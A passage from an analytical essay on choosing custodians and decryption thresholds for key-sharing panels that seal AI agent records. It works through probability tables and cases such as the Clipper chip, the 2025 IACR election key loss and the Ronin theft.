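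Courts are more useful for deciding whether to open a record than for holding part of the key. A judge who has heard both sides can issue an order, and the custodians can act on it. If the court also held a share, someone who broke into its systems might get both the share and a convincing order to show the other custodians. US federal courts would also probably need new legislation before they could guard keys for companies that have no case before them. Custodians should confirm an order with the court before they help, because forgery is a real risk. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap on a love interest running for about a year.

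### Regulators

Regulators are awkward custodians of agent records because they have much more use for them than courts do. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's article. Such demands help the government gather evidence before it sues. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

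Investigating companies is the FTC's job, but if it held a share of the key to Anthropic's agent records, it would be voting on its own requests to open them. On a 3-of-5 panel, it would have to persuade two other custodians instead of three, and it might have legal powers over both of them.

A regulator also collects confidential information from everyone it supervises, so it attracts spies. From May 2023 until February 2025, an intruder had access to roughly 150,000 emails belonging to about 103 staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks (Murphy and Bleiberg, *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year*, 2025). The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". In a letter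 to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that the intruder had used an account with administrator privileges, that a contractor managed the email system, and that Microsoft had noticed the intrusion.

Requests, court orders and partial decryptions could easily pass through a custodian's email, even if a careful custodian wouldn't keep its share there. The intruder would then have seen which records the panel was about to open. The agency also failed for about 21 months to notice an outsider with an administrator's powers, so a custodian like that can't promise to notice the theft of a share.

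The EU AI Act lets regulators see logs without holding a key. Under Article 21, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must give access to the system's automatic logs to any national authority that makes a reasoned request. Providers and the organizations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The duties would not cover an agent that purchases pump seals, because it falls into neither group.

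Sealing could create a loophole here, because the duty covers only logs under the provider's control. An operator that has given every share to outsiders might argue that it no longer controls the readable log. To prevent this, the contract that sets up the panel should list a valid request from a regulator as a reason to open a record.

Politics can also disrupt regulators that hold key shares. President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. A month earlier, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had closed its headquarters and told its staff to stop work. Had the bureau held a key share, a panel that needed it that week might not have got an answer. Judges have more protection, but it isn't complete. At a March 2026 meeting of the judiciary's policy-making body, Senator Richard Durbin spoke about threats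 to judicial independence from Trump and administration officials, a person familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg Government.

### The Clipper chip's escrow agents

In 1993 the US government tried to reassure the public by dividing keys between two of its own departments. The keys were for the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency had developed. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government split a copy of it into two parts and planned to give them to separate "escrow agents", which made a 2-of-2 panel. An agency with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts, put the key together, and decrypt whatever that telephone sent. Investigators would therefore have the whole key, which no one ever gets in threshold decryption.

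In February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named the two escrow agents: NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. The administration said it had picked them because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly when investigators encountered encrypted calls. Jo Ann Harris, an assistant attorney general, told a Senate hearing that May that the administration had also looked for technical experience and a good reputation with the public. These criteria are sensible, but none concerns whom the agents answered to.

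Critics objected that both agents sat in the executive branch, alongside the FBI and other agencies that would request keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said "key surrender" would be a more honest name than "key escrow". The president could replace the head of either agent's department, and the Treasury had its own investigators because it then included the Secret Service.

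The government pointed to its published procedures, under which an escrow agent would release its part of a key only after the requesting agency certified that it had legal authority. The agents would therefore rely on the agency's word, and a violation of the procedures would not give a defendant grounds to have the evidence thrown out. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore conceded in a letter to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system should allow escrow agents from the private sector.

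By 1996 the Clipper chip had failed, and the Justice Department had been the only significant buyer of telephones that used it. The choice of escrow agents was only one cause. The cipher was also secret, foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and strong encryption software was free. But the criticism of the agents was right, and it applies directly to sealed records. If one person can dismiss the heads of two custodians, the panel should count those custodians as one.

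### Trust companies, universities and evaluators

Private trustees avoid some of these problems. Trust companies look after other people's property and have no stake in pump seals. They can sign a contract that requires an answer within three days and carry insurance. They are weakest where their business interests are involved, because they want to keep their clients and the operator usually has more work to offer. Some trustees also follow written instructions without checking them. If another firm buys the trust company, the key share goes with it, possibly to the supplier's own bank, so the contract should require the panel to approve any new owner.

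Universities last longer than most companies and have people who understand the cryptography. Their researchers might want to read agent records, but a university can give the share to its archive or legal office, which also keeps it from being lost when a professor leaves. Political pressure is a bigger worry, because a university that depends on government grants could lose funding if it refuses when the government wants a record opened. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands.

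Organizations that test AI systems understand agent records better than any other candidate. One of them, the nonprofit METR, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require certain redactions in what they publish.

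METR has used this position to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

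A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges compares this with auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The public disagreement in November suggests that METR's judgment is more independent than Gyges allows, but it doesn't show that METR has any authority Anthropic can't revoke.

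METR would depend less on Anthropic as a custodian than as an evaluator. An evaluator needs the company's cooperation every day, but a custodian needs only its share and the right to use it. If the contract didn't let Anthropic take the share back, and METR kept it off Anthropic's equipment, METR could still help open a record after losing its desks at Anthropic. However, METR studies how AI models behave, so it could want to read a record for its own research. If it asked to open one, its share should not count toward the threshold for that request.

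### Shares for thousands of strangers

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who found a way for users to defeat Clipper's escrow in 1994, sketched a system without any trusted institutions in *Oblivious Key Escrow* (1996). It would split a key into a very large number of shares and send them to random participants on a network, hiding who received them. Anyone who wanted the key back would have to broadcast a request to the whole network. Each holder would then decide whether the request met the owner's conditions, and send in a share if it did.

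In Blaze's design, nobody knows who the holders are, so nobody can bribe or threaten them. The requester can reach them only through a public announcement, so nobody can recover the key quietly. An ordinary panel offers neither protection. It could announce every request publicly, but colluding custodians would skip the announcement.

The weakness of giving shares to strangers is that many stop responding over time. Suppose 1,000 people hold shares and any 100 can open a record. If 15% still respond four years later, about 150 shares arrive and the record opens. If 8% respond, about 80 arrive and the record is almost certainly lost. Those who do respond are unpaid, know nothing about the case, and must judge a dispute about pump seals from a broadcast message that also reveals the dispute to every competitor. This method might suit a record of great public interest, such as what an agent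 did during a major blackout, but it would be a poor fit for a $54,000 dispute.

### How to stack a panel

A list of respectable institutions gives little protection if one side chooses from it. On the 3-of-5 panel, the manufacturer holds one share. If it also appoints the neutral custodians, it needs only two of them to do as it asks, perhaps its own bank and a nonprofit it funds. Bettinger, Barbero and Hasan (2022), in *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting*, found the same weakness in an electronic voting protocol where the organizer of a referendum chose the participants who jointly counted the votes. A dishonest organizer could fill the group with people who would pool their shares and read everyone's ballot.

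An operator can also stack the panel slowly, without any single appointment looking suspicious. Suppose one neutral custodian's term ends each year and the manufacturer names the successor. After two years it has two friendly custodians, who together can open old records as well as new ones because successors receive shares of the same key.

Pay can have the same effect without any change of custodian. The limit on shares covers those held by a party and anyone it pays, so a manufacturer that pays the neutral custodians counts as holding four of the five shares. A custodian paid only when records open has a reason to approve weak requests, and one that relies on the operator to renew its contract each year has a reason to please the operator. The two companies could instead pay into a fund when they set up the panel. The fund would pay each custodian a fixed yearly fee, plus a fee per request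 that is the same whether the custodian agrees or refuses. Neither company should be able to dismiss a custodian on its own, and nobody should be able to dismiss one while a request is pending.

### Drawing custodians at random

The companies can also take the choice out of everyone's hands. Bettinger and colleagues propose drawing the members at random, in a way that everyone can check. If M of the P candidates in the pool would collude, and the draw picks n of them, the chance of getting exactly m colluders is

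C(M, m) × C(P − M, n − m) ÷ C(P, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Take a pool of 30 institutions, of which 6 would collude, and a 3-of-5 panel made up entirely of neutral custodians. There are 142,506 possible panels, and 5,886 of them contain three or more colluders, so the chance of a bad draw is 4.1%. An appointing body that knew the six and could choose freely would get a bad panel every time. If the operator holds a share and is dishonest, the odds are worse, because it needs only two of the three neutrals:

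| Colluders in a pool of 30 | Five neutrals, at least three collude | Three neutrals, at least two collude with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 25.1% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row shows that an operator that fills half the list with friends has an even chance of controlling the panel, and it can still defend the result by pointing to a fair lottery. Bettinger and colleagues can assume an honest list because theirs is a public register of voters, where people would notice missing or extra names. No such register exists for custodians. The two companies could each propose names and strike some of the other's, much as lawyers strike jurors.

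Someone could also repeat the draw in private until it produced the panel they wanted. If each draw has a 4.1% chance of producing a bad panel, 17 draws give better than even odds of getting at least one. The companies can prevent this by agreeing on a numbered list of candidates and a formula, then feeding in the results of a future national lottery whose date they have fixed in advance. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. This does not stop a company from bribing custodians once it knows who they are.

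Bettinger and colleagues also describe a second method, which uses a map of who knows whom to pick members who are socially far apart. It would tend to avoid choosing two nonprofits that share an office. But somebody has to draw the map, and leaving out a few friendships would change who is picked.

### Matching custodians to records

For the pump-seal panel, the three neutral shares could go to a trust company, a university archive and a nonprofit, each chosen from a list both companies have accepted. A court or an arbitrator would decide whether to open the record but hold no share. Regulators would have the right to request that the record be opened.

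If an agent could endanger the public, for example by controlling power grid equipment, a regulator's expertise may justify giving the regulator a key share, even though it has an interest in the content of the records. The regulator should hold only one share, and no other custodian should answer to the same government.

| Custodian | Interest in the content | Keeping a share secret | Answering within days | Lasting for years | Political pressure | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss it |
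|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually none | Poor in the US, where hackers had access for years | Good, except during outages | Very good, if staff keep track of the share | Life tenure protects judges, but Congress controls the budget | The government appoints and pays; removing a US district judge takes impeachment |
| Regulator | High, especially during an investigation | Poor at the OCC, where an intruder stayed for 21 months | Uncertain | Good, but a new government can halt its work | High | The government, sometimes the president alone |
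| Trust company | Low | Probably good, with little public evidence | Good, if the contract sets a deadline | Good, but another firm may buy it | Moderate | The parties, by contract |
| University | Some, for research | Depends on which office holds the share | Fair, if a permanent office holds the share | Very good | High if it relies on government grants | Its own board runs it; the parties can pay for the service |
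| AI evaluator | High | Unproven, and it must avoid the operator's equipment | Fair, with a small staff | Uncertain | Moderate | Its own board runs it, but it may need the operator's goodwill |
| Thousands of strangers | Very low | Good, since nobody knows who holds shares | Uncertain | Poor | Very low | A random draw picks them, and nobody pays or can dismiss them |

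## Setting the threshold from the risks of improper opening and lock-out

The pump-seal panel now has five custodians: the manufacturer, the supplier, a trust company, a university archive and a nonprofit. The manufacturer and the supplier still have to decide how many of the five must agree to open a record. A higher threshold lowers the risk of an improper opening but raises the risk of a lock-out, and the size of each effect depends on how reliable the custodians are.

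### Calculating the two risks

The calculation needs two estimates about a typical custodian. Let p be the chance that someone misuses the custodian's share during the record's life, whether that is the custodian, a thief or a government that seizes it. Let q be the chance that the share is missing when the panel needs it, because the custodian has lost it, closed down or refuses to help. For now, suppose that all custodians have the same p and q and that they fail independently. (Two custodians that use the same software supplier don't, and their joint risk can be much higher.)

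An improper opening takes at least t misused shares. Its probability is therefore the chance of exactly t misused shares, plus the chance of exactly t + 1, and so on up to n:

P(improper opening) = sum over i from t to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

A lock-out takes at least n − t + 1 missing shares, so the sum starts there:

P(lock-out) = sum over j from n − t + 1 to n of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

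Suppose p is 5% and q is 10%. On a 4-of-5 panel, there are five ways to have exactly four misused shares, each with a chance of 0.05⁴ × 0.95, which comes to 0.00297%. Five misused shares add another 0.00003%, for a total of 0.003%. The same method fills in the rest of the table:

| Threshold | Improper opening | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
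| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

### Putting a price on each failure

If the two failures were equally bad, 3-of-5 would be the best choice because its two percentages have the smallest sum. If one is worse, the companies should multiply each percentage by the harm that failure would cause before adding them.

Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 prevents an improper opening only when there are exactly three misused shares, which has a chance of 0.113%. It causes a lock-out when exactly two shares are missing, which has a chance of 7.29%. The move therefore pays only if an improper opening costs more than about 65 times as much as a lock-out. In general, t + 1 beats t once the cost ratio exceeds

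(q ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵗ × ((1 − q) ÷ p)ᵗ

With these inputs, 2-of-5 is best for ratios from 0.002 to 0.38, 3-of-5 from 0.38 to 65, and 4-of-5 from 65 to about 11,000. The top of each range is about 171 times the bottom, so a rough estimate of the ratio is usually enough to choose the threshold.

The companies should count costs for all the records under one key, because anyone who controls t shares can open every one of them. A lock-out matters only for the records that someone needs. Suppose the key seals 2,000 orders, and five of them lead to disputes over $54,000 each. A lock-out then costs at most $270,000, and probably less, because an arbitrator can still decide on other evidence. If each exposed order costs the manufacturer $500 in later negotiations, an improper opening costs $1 million. That is about 4 times the cost of a lock-out, which favors 3-of-5. If the lock-out cost only a tenth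 as much, the ratio would be 37, which would still favor 3-of-5. The companies should also include the losses to rival suppliers whose quotes are in the exposed records, even though neither company bears those losses.

Researchers have studied the same choice for cryptocurrency wallets, usually with a cost ratio of 1, because the owner loses the same coins in a theft as in a lock-out. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat the threshold as a fraction τ of all the keys. They assume that the owner can still reach enough keys with probability 1 − (a/2)τ², and that a thief can do so with probability 1 − (b/2)τ². The expected loss is smallest at τ = √((b − a) ÷ ab). If a is 1 and b is 2.5, τ is 0.77, which is close to a 4-of-5 threshold.

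Ray and Saraswathi conclude that a user who makes keys harder to steal should raise the threshold, which they admit sounds backwards. The binomial formulas give the opposite answer. If the custodians halve p to 2.5%, an improper opening must be about 490 times as harmful as a lock-out before 4-of-5 beats 3-of-5, instead of 65 times. When shares are harder to steal, requiring a fourth share prevents fewer improper openings. The results differ because Ray and Saraswathi chose a curve in which better security makes each increase in the threshold more effective against a thief. The binomial formulas count actual shares, so they are the better guide for a panel. Under both approaches, custodians who rarely lose their shares can use a higher threshold.

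### Adjusting for shares that the parties hold

The formulas assume that every custodian is neutral and fails by accident. On the pump-seal panel, one company will usually offer its share in a dispute while the other withholds its own, so the neutrals must supply the remaining t − 1. A supplier who is just curious about the ceiling price also starts with one share and needs t − 1 from the neutrals.

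A panel on which each side holds one share should therefore use the formulas with n − 2 custodians and a threshold of t − 1. With p at 5% and q at 10%, the difference is large:

| Panel | Neutrals needed | Lock-out if all were neutral | Lock-out when one side refuses | Improper opening if all were neutral | Improper opening by one curious side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 of 1 | 2.8% | 10% | 0.73% | 5% |
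| 3-of-5 | 2 of 3 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 4-of-7 | 3 of 5 | 0.27% | 0.86% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

To get the protection that the formulas promise for five neutral custodians, the two companies need a 4-of-7 panel.

### The IACR election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading professional body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its election for directors and officers. It had used Helios, an open-source online voting system, and set it up so that each of the three election committee members held part of the key and all three parts were needed for the count. Two members uploaded their decryption shares, but the third had lost the private key, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

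The association's announcement, reposted by Gutmann (2025), called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that the 3-of-3 rule kept any two trustees from colluding to learn the result or read individual votes. On November 21, the association annulled the election and started a new one with the same candidates and voters. Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost the key, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also switched to a 2-of-3 rule and promised written procedures for trustees.

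Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had already described this weakness in *REACTIVE*, calling the all-keys setup in Helios and similar systems "even more fragile" than a single key, because losing any one key stops the count. They also gave a simple remedy for three trustees sitting around a table, in which each hands a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys between them, which would have saved the election.

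If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14.3% of the time. It still works about six times out of seven, so a few trouble-free elections are weak evidence that it is safe. The new 2-of-3 rule fails only 0.7% of the time, but it gives up the protection the association had wanted, because any two trustees can now collude. A reader named Gary Sturgess asked about this risk in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Another commenter, Clive Robinson, recommended 3-of-5, which requires three colluders and still works if two keys are lost.

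| Rule | Lock-out if q = 5% | Improper opening if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

heise online's *WTF* described the move to 2-of-3 as a slight weakening of security. With these inputs, it makes a lock-out about 20 times less likely but an improper opening 58 times more likely. The old rule was the better of the two only if exposed ballots were more than 19 times as bad as a failed count. That isn't absurd for an election, because members can vote again within weeks but nobody can make exposed ballots secret again. It would be harder to defend for the pump-seal record, because the two agents can't repeat their negotiation to show what happened the first time.

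### How many dishonest custodians a panel can survive

Probabilities are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses which custodians to bribe and stops once enough have accepted. It is safer to ask how many dishonest custodians the panel can tolerate. Suppose m custodians collude and the rest are honest and available.

The limits on a party's own shares also apply to a group of m dishonest custodians. m must be less than t to keep the record secret, and at most n − t to guarantee that the record opens even if they all refuse. So t must be at least m + 1 and at most n − m, which is possible only if n is at least 2m + 1. A panel therefore needs at least three custodians to withstand one dishonest member, and at least five to withstand two.

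*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) gives the same two limits for a cryptocurrency wallet, which can withstand attacks that leak up to t − 1 keys and failures that lose up to n − t. *ETHTID* (2021), by Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, describes a system that releases a key at a set time. It applies the same limit of n − t to custodians who fail, take a bribe or give in to threats. All of these custodians count as missing when a record has to be opened.

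If f honest custodians may also lose their shares, the panel must be able to open the records without m + f shares, so t can be at most n − m − f and n must be at least 2m + f + 1. To tolerate two dishonest custodians and two honest losses, a panel needs seven members and a threshold of three. The more familiar 4-of-7 panel could not open the records in that case, because only three shares would be left.

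A threshold above a simple majority also needs a more careful setup. In the basic version of Pedersen's joint key generation, a custodian who publishes last can choose numbers that make the panel's public key match a private key they already know. Benaloh and colleagues show this attack on a 3-of-3 panel, where all the honest custodian's checks still pass. The checks are certain to catch the cheating only if the number of honest custodians making them is at least the number needed to open a record. By the same reasoning, two dishonest custodians could control the key of a 4-of-5 panel from the start, even though opening a record should take four. To prevent this, the custodians can commit to their numbers before seeing anyone else's, or prove that they know the secrets behind them. A buyer considering a high threshold should ask which of these protections the software uses.

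### Why a majority is the usual choice

A simple majority, such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, tolerates more dishonest custodians than any other threshold on a panel of the same odd size. It also does well against accidents. If p and q both equal x, a majority on any odd-sized panel makes the two failures equally likely. It also has the lowest expected harm unless one failure is more than (1 − x) ÷ x times as harmful as the other. When x is 5%, that ratio is 19. This helps explain why majorities work in so many settings.

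Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, reached a similar result in a different way. In his model, a key can be safe, lost, leaked (the owner and the thief both have it) or stolen (only the thief has it). He compared all 18 possible rules for three keys, including rules that treat the keys differently, and found that 2-of-3 was best when losses and leaks were about equally likely. Requiring all three keys was best when leaks were much more common than losses, and accepting any one key was best when losses were much more common. Designers often start with a threshold near a half even for much larger groups. *Towards the ideals of Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery* (2025), for example, splits a user's key among their contacts, with a default of 20 trustees and a 50% threshold.

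A majority is the wrong choice when one kind of failure is much more likely or harmful than the other. Suppose the custodians are small archives that almost never leak their shares but often lose them, with p at 1% and q at 25%. A 3-of-5 panel has a 10.4% chance of a lock-out. A 2-of-5 panel has a 1.6% chance of a lock-out and only a 0.1% chance of an improper opening. The lower threshold is better unless an improper opening is more than about 90 times as harmful as a lock-out. But all five custodians would have to be neutral, because a manufacturer and a supplier with one share each could open a 2-of-5 record together.

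### Adding custodians

A larger panel reduces both risks if the new custodians are as good as the old ones. With p at 5% and q at 10%, neutral panels with a majority threshold have these risks:

| Panel | Improper opening | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

The number of custodians matters as well as the fraction who must agree. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent and leave the difference to later work. With the same inputs, a 4-of-6 panel has a 0.009% risk of improper opening, about 84 times lower than a 2-of-3 panel, and a 1.6% risk of lock-out, compared with 2.8% for 2-of-3.

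The new custodians are often worse than the original ones, because the companies probably picked the best candidates first. Eyal warns that spreading keys among more people can mean relying on less trustworthy ones. If filling seven seats raises the average q from 10% to 20%, a 4-of-7 panel has a 3.3% chance of a lock-out, compared with 0.86% for the original 3-of-5.

Adding one custodian to a panel with an odd number of custodians can even do harm. A custodian who defects to one side may both help that side open records improperly and refuse to help anyone else, which Eyal calls theft. Two defectors can defeat a 2-of-3 panel. Two can also defeat a panel of four, by opening records if the threshold is two or blocking every opening if it is three. A panel of four has six possible pairs of defectors, while a panel of three has three. If each custodian has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance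 of failure rises from 0.03% with three custodians to 0.06% with four. In Eyal's calculations with theft alone, the best rule for an even number of keys was to ignore one of them.

For the same reason, two custodians can be worse than one. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost, a 2% chance of leaking and a 1% chance of being stolen. A single key fails 5% of the time. Two keys fail 5.95% of the time, whether opening the records requires both keys or either one.

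### Keeping records longer

Both p and q grow with time. If a share has a 1% chance of misuse each year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The risk to the whole panel grows much faster, because it depends on several shares:

| Years | One particular share misused | At least three of five misused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.75% |

Keeping a record ten times as long makes an improper opening on a 3-of-5 panel more than 750 times as likely. If shares also have a 1% yearly chance of going missing, the risk of a lock-out grows by the same factor. Keeping the record longer can also change the best threshold. An improper opening must be 99 times as harmful as a lock-out to justify 4-of-5 for a record kept one year, but only 9.5 times as harmful for one kept ten years.

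Replacing the shares every year prevents most of this growth. A thief then needs three shares from the same year. The chance of that over ten years is about 0.01%, compared with 0.75% without replacement. The custodians can also give a new share to anyone who has lost theirs, as long as t good shares remain. But replacement doesn't help against a dishonest custodian, who receives a new share to misuse.

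Ray and Saraswathi suggest changing the threshold over time instead. In their example, a company's bitcoin needs two of three executives in the first year and one of three after that, and after five years the chair alone can spend it. In their model, the owner gradually loses keys, but such a schedule is justified only if a thief's chances also change over time. The threshold should fall if those chances shrink, and rise if they grow faster than the owner loses keys. Bitcoin can enforce a schedule automatically, but custodians of sealed records would have to create new shares for each new threshold and destroy the old ones.

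It is usually better to destroy records that nobody needs any more. The companies could use a new panel key each year and have the custodians erase their shares of the old key once the time to sue has passed. On a 3-of-5 panel, the records become unreadable once three custodians have erased every copy of their shares. A yearly key also limits an improper opening to one year's records.

### Working with uncertain estimates

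The hardest part is estimating p and q. Eyal wrote that studies measuring how often keys fail were "critically missing", and his own figures are only illustrations. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, point out that anyone who designs such a rule is estimating these probabilities, at least implicitly. For example, companies that choose 3-of-3 because it sounds safe are assuming that custodians hardly ever lose their shares.

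Drills provide some evidence about q. If five custodians complete every quarterly drill for three years, that makes 60 successes. If the drills are independent, the companies can be 95% confident that a custodian misses fewer than about 5% of them. However, a custodian who cooperates in drills may still refuse in a real dispute. Drills provide almost no evidence about p, because someone can copy a share without leaving a trace. The range for p should therefore usually be proportionally wider than the range for q.

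With ranges instead of single numbers, the companies can calculate the expected cost at every combination of the extremes. Suppose p is between 2% and 10%, q is between 5% and 20%, a lock-out costs $10,000 and an improper opening costs $100,000. The expected costs for five neutral custodians are:

| p | q | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | $385 | $19 | $226 |
| 10% | 5% | $8,146 | $868 | $272 |
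| 2% | 20% | $451 | $587 | $2,627 |
| 10% | 20% | $8,213 | $1,435 | $2,673 |

Each of the three thresholds is cheapest in at least one row, so the best choice depends on which estimates are right. In any row, 3-of-5 costs at most $596 more than the cheapest option, compared with up to $2,176 more for 4-of-5 and $7,874 more for 2-of-5. Companies that can't narrow their estimates should therefore choose 3-of-5, which has the smallest worst-case gap. If the $1,435 that 3-of-5 costs in one row is still too much, they need better custodians or more of them, because both other thresholds cost more in that row.

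## Finding custodians that would fail together

Adding custodians or choosing better ones lowers the risks only if they fail separately. If five custodians keep their shares with one hosting company, an intruder can get all five shares by breaking into that company. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event exposes or disables several shares. Custodians can also fail together because they run the same software, bought the same device, depend on the same funder, or act on the same person's instructions.

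### Adding a common cause to the arithmetic

Let c be the chance that a single event exposes every share. If the event doesn't happen, the earlier formula for improper opening still applies, so the total risk is

P(improper opening) = c + (1 − c) × P(improper opening without the event)

With c at 1% and each share's own risk of misuse still at 5%, the results for five neutral custodians are:

| Threshold | Without the shared event | With the shared event |
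|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.00003% |

If there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes every share, no threshold or panel size can bring the risk of an improper opening below 1%. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 then lowers that risk by only a tenth, though it would make an improper opening almost 40 times less likely if no such event were possible. A 1% chance of an event that destroys every share likewise raises the lock-out risk of a 3-of-5 panel from 0.86% to 1.8%.

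Most shared events reach only some of the custodians. Suppose a hosting service has a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes every share it stores, on top of each share's own 5% risk:

| Shares with the hosting service | Improper opening, 3-of-5 | Improper opening, 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.49% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

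The risk jumps once the service stores as many shares as the threshold, because a single break-in can then expose enough shares to open the records. The limits on one party's shares, t − 1 and n − t, therefore also apply to the combined shares of custodians who have anything in common. On a 3-of-5 panel, both limits are two shares.

A majority panel of any size therefore needs at least three suppliers for each thing its custodians depend on. With only two, one supplier would serve the holders of at least three shares out of five, or four out of seven, which is a majority.

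The limits are tighter when the manufacturer and the supplier hold shares, because either can add its own share to those exposed by a common failure. On the pump-seal panel, a company trying to open a record on its own needs shares from two of the three neutral custodians. Its chance of getting them is 0.73% if the custodians fail independently, but 5.7% if two of them use the hosting service with the 5% risk, so no two neutral custodians on that panel should share a dependency.

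### Shared causes that nobody has listed

Companies will never find every shared cause, so reliability engineers also use an overall estimate called the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses it to measure how independent an auditor of AI agents is from the agents it audits. Companies can also apply it to custodians. If each share has a 5% risk of misuse and a tenth of that risk comes from events that expose every share, the risk of improper opening on a 3-of-5 panel is 0.59%, about five times the risk with independent custodians.

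The right beta factor for a panel is unknown. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, that gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for electronic components of deliberately different designs. That would put the 3-of-5 panel between 0.14% and 0.35%. They also cite a study in which nine AI models from seven families judged other models' answers, and their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. From this they derive a beta factor of up to 46%. At 46%, the panel would be at 2.3%. They caution that the figure may not apply even to audits, and custodians are less similar still to what the study tested.

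Buying from different suppliers doesn't entirely remove the risk that custodians will fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs were hard for all the programmers. Custodians with different software could still all misread the same ambiguous court order.

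In the paper's model, a single auditor built on different technology can be more useful than any number of similar ones, because it takes only one auditor that detects a fault. But a single custodian with different software can't protect a 3-of-5 panel in this way, because the other four can open the record without it.

### Ronin, Harmony and Bybit

Cryptocurrency thefts are the clearest examples, because the rules and the losses are public. The FBI attributed all three thefts below to North Korean hackers.

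Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, withdrawals from it needed approval from five of its nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. It could also sign for a fifth, which belonged to the Axie DAO, a community organization that had given Sky Mavis permission in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On March 23, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used all five approvals to take about $620 million. The company noticed six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

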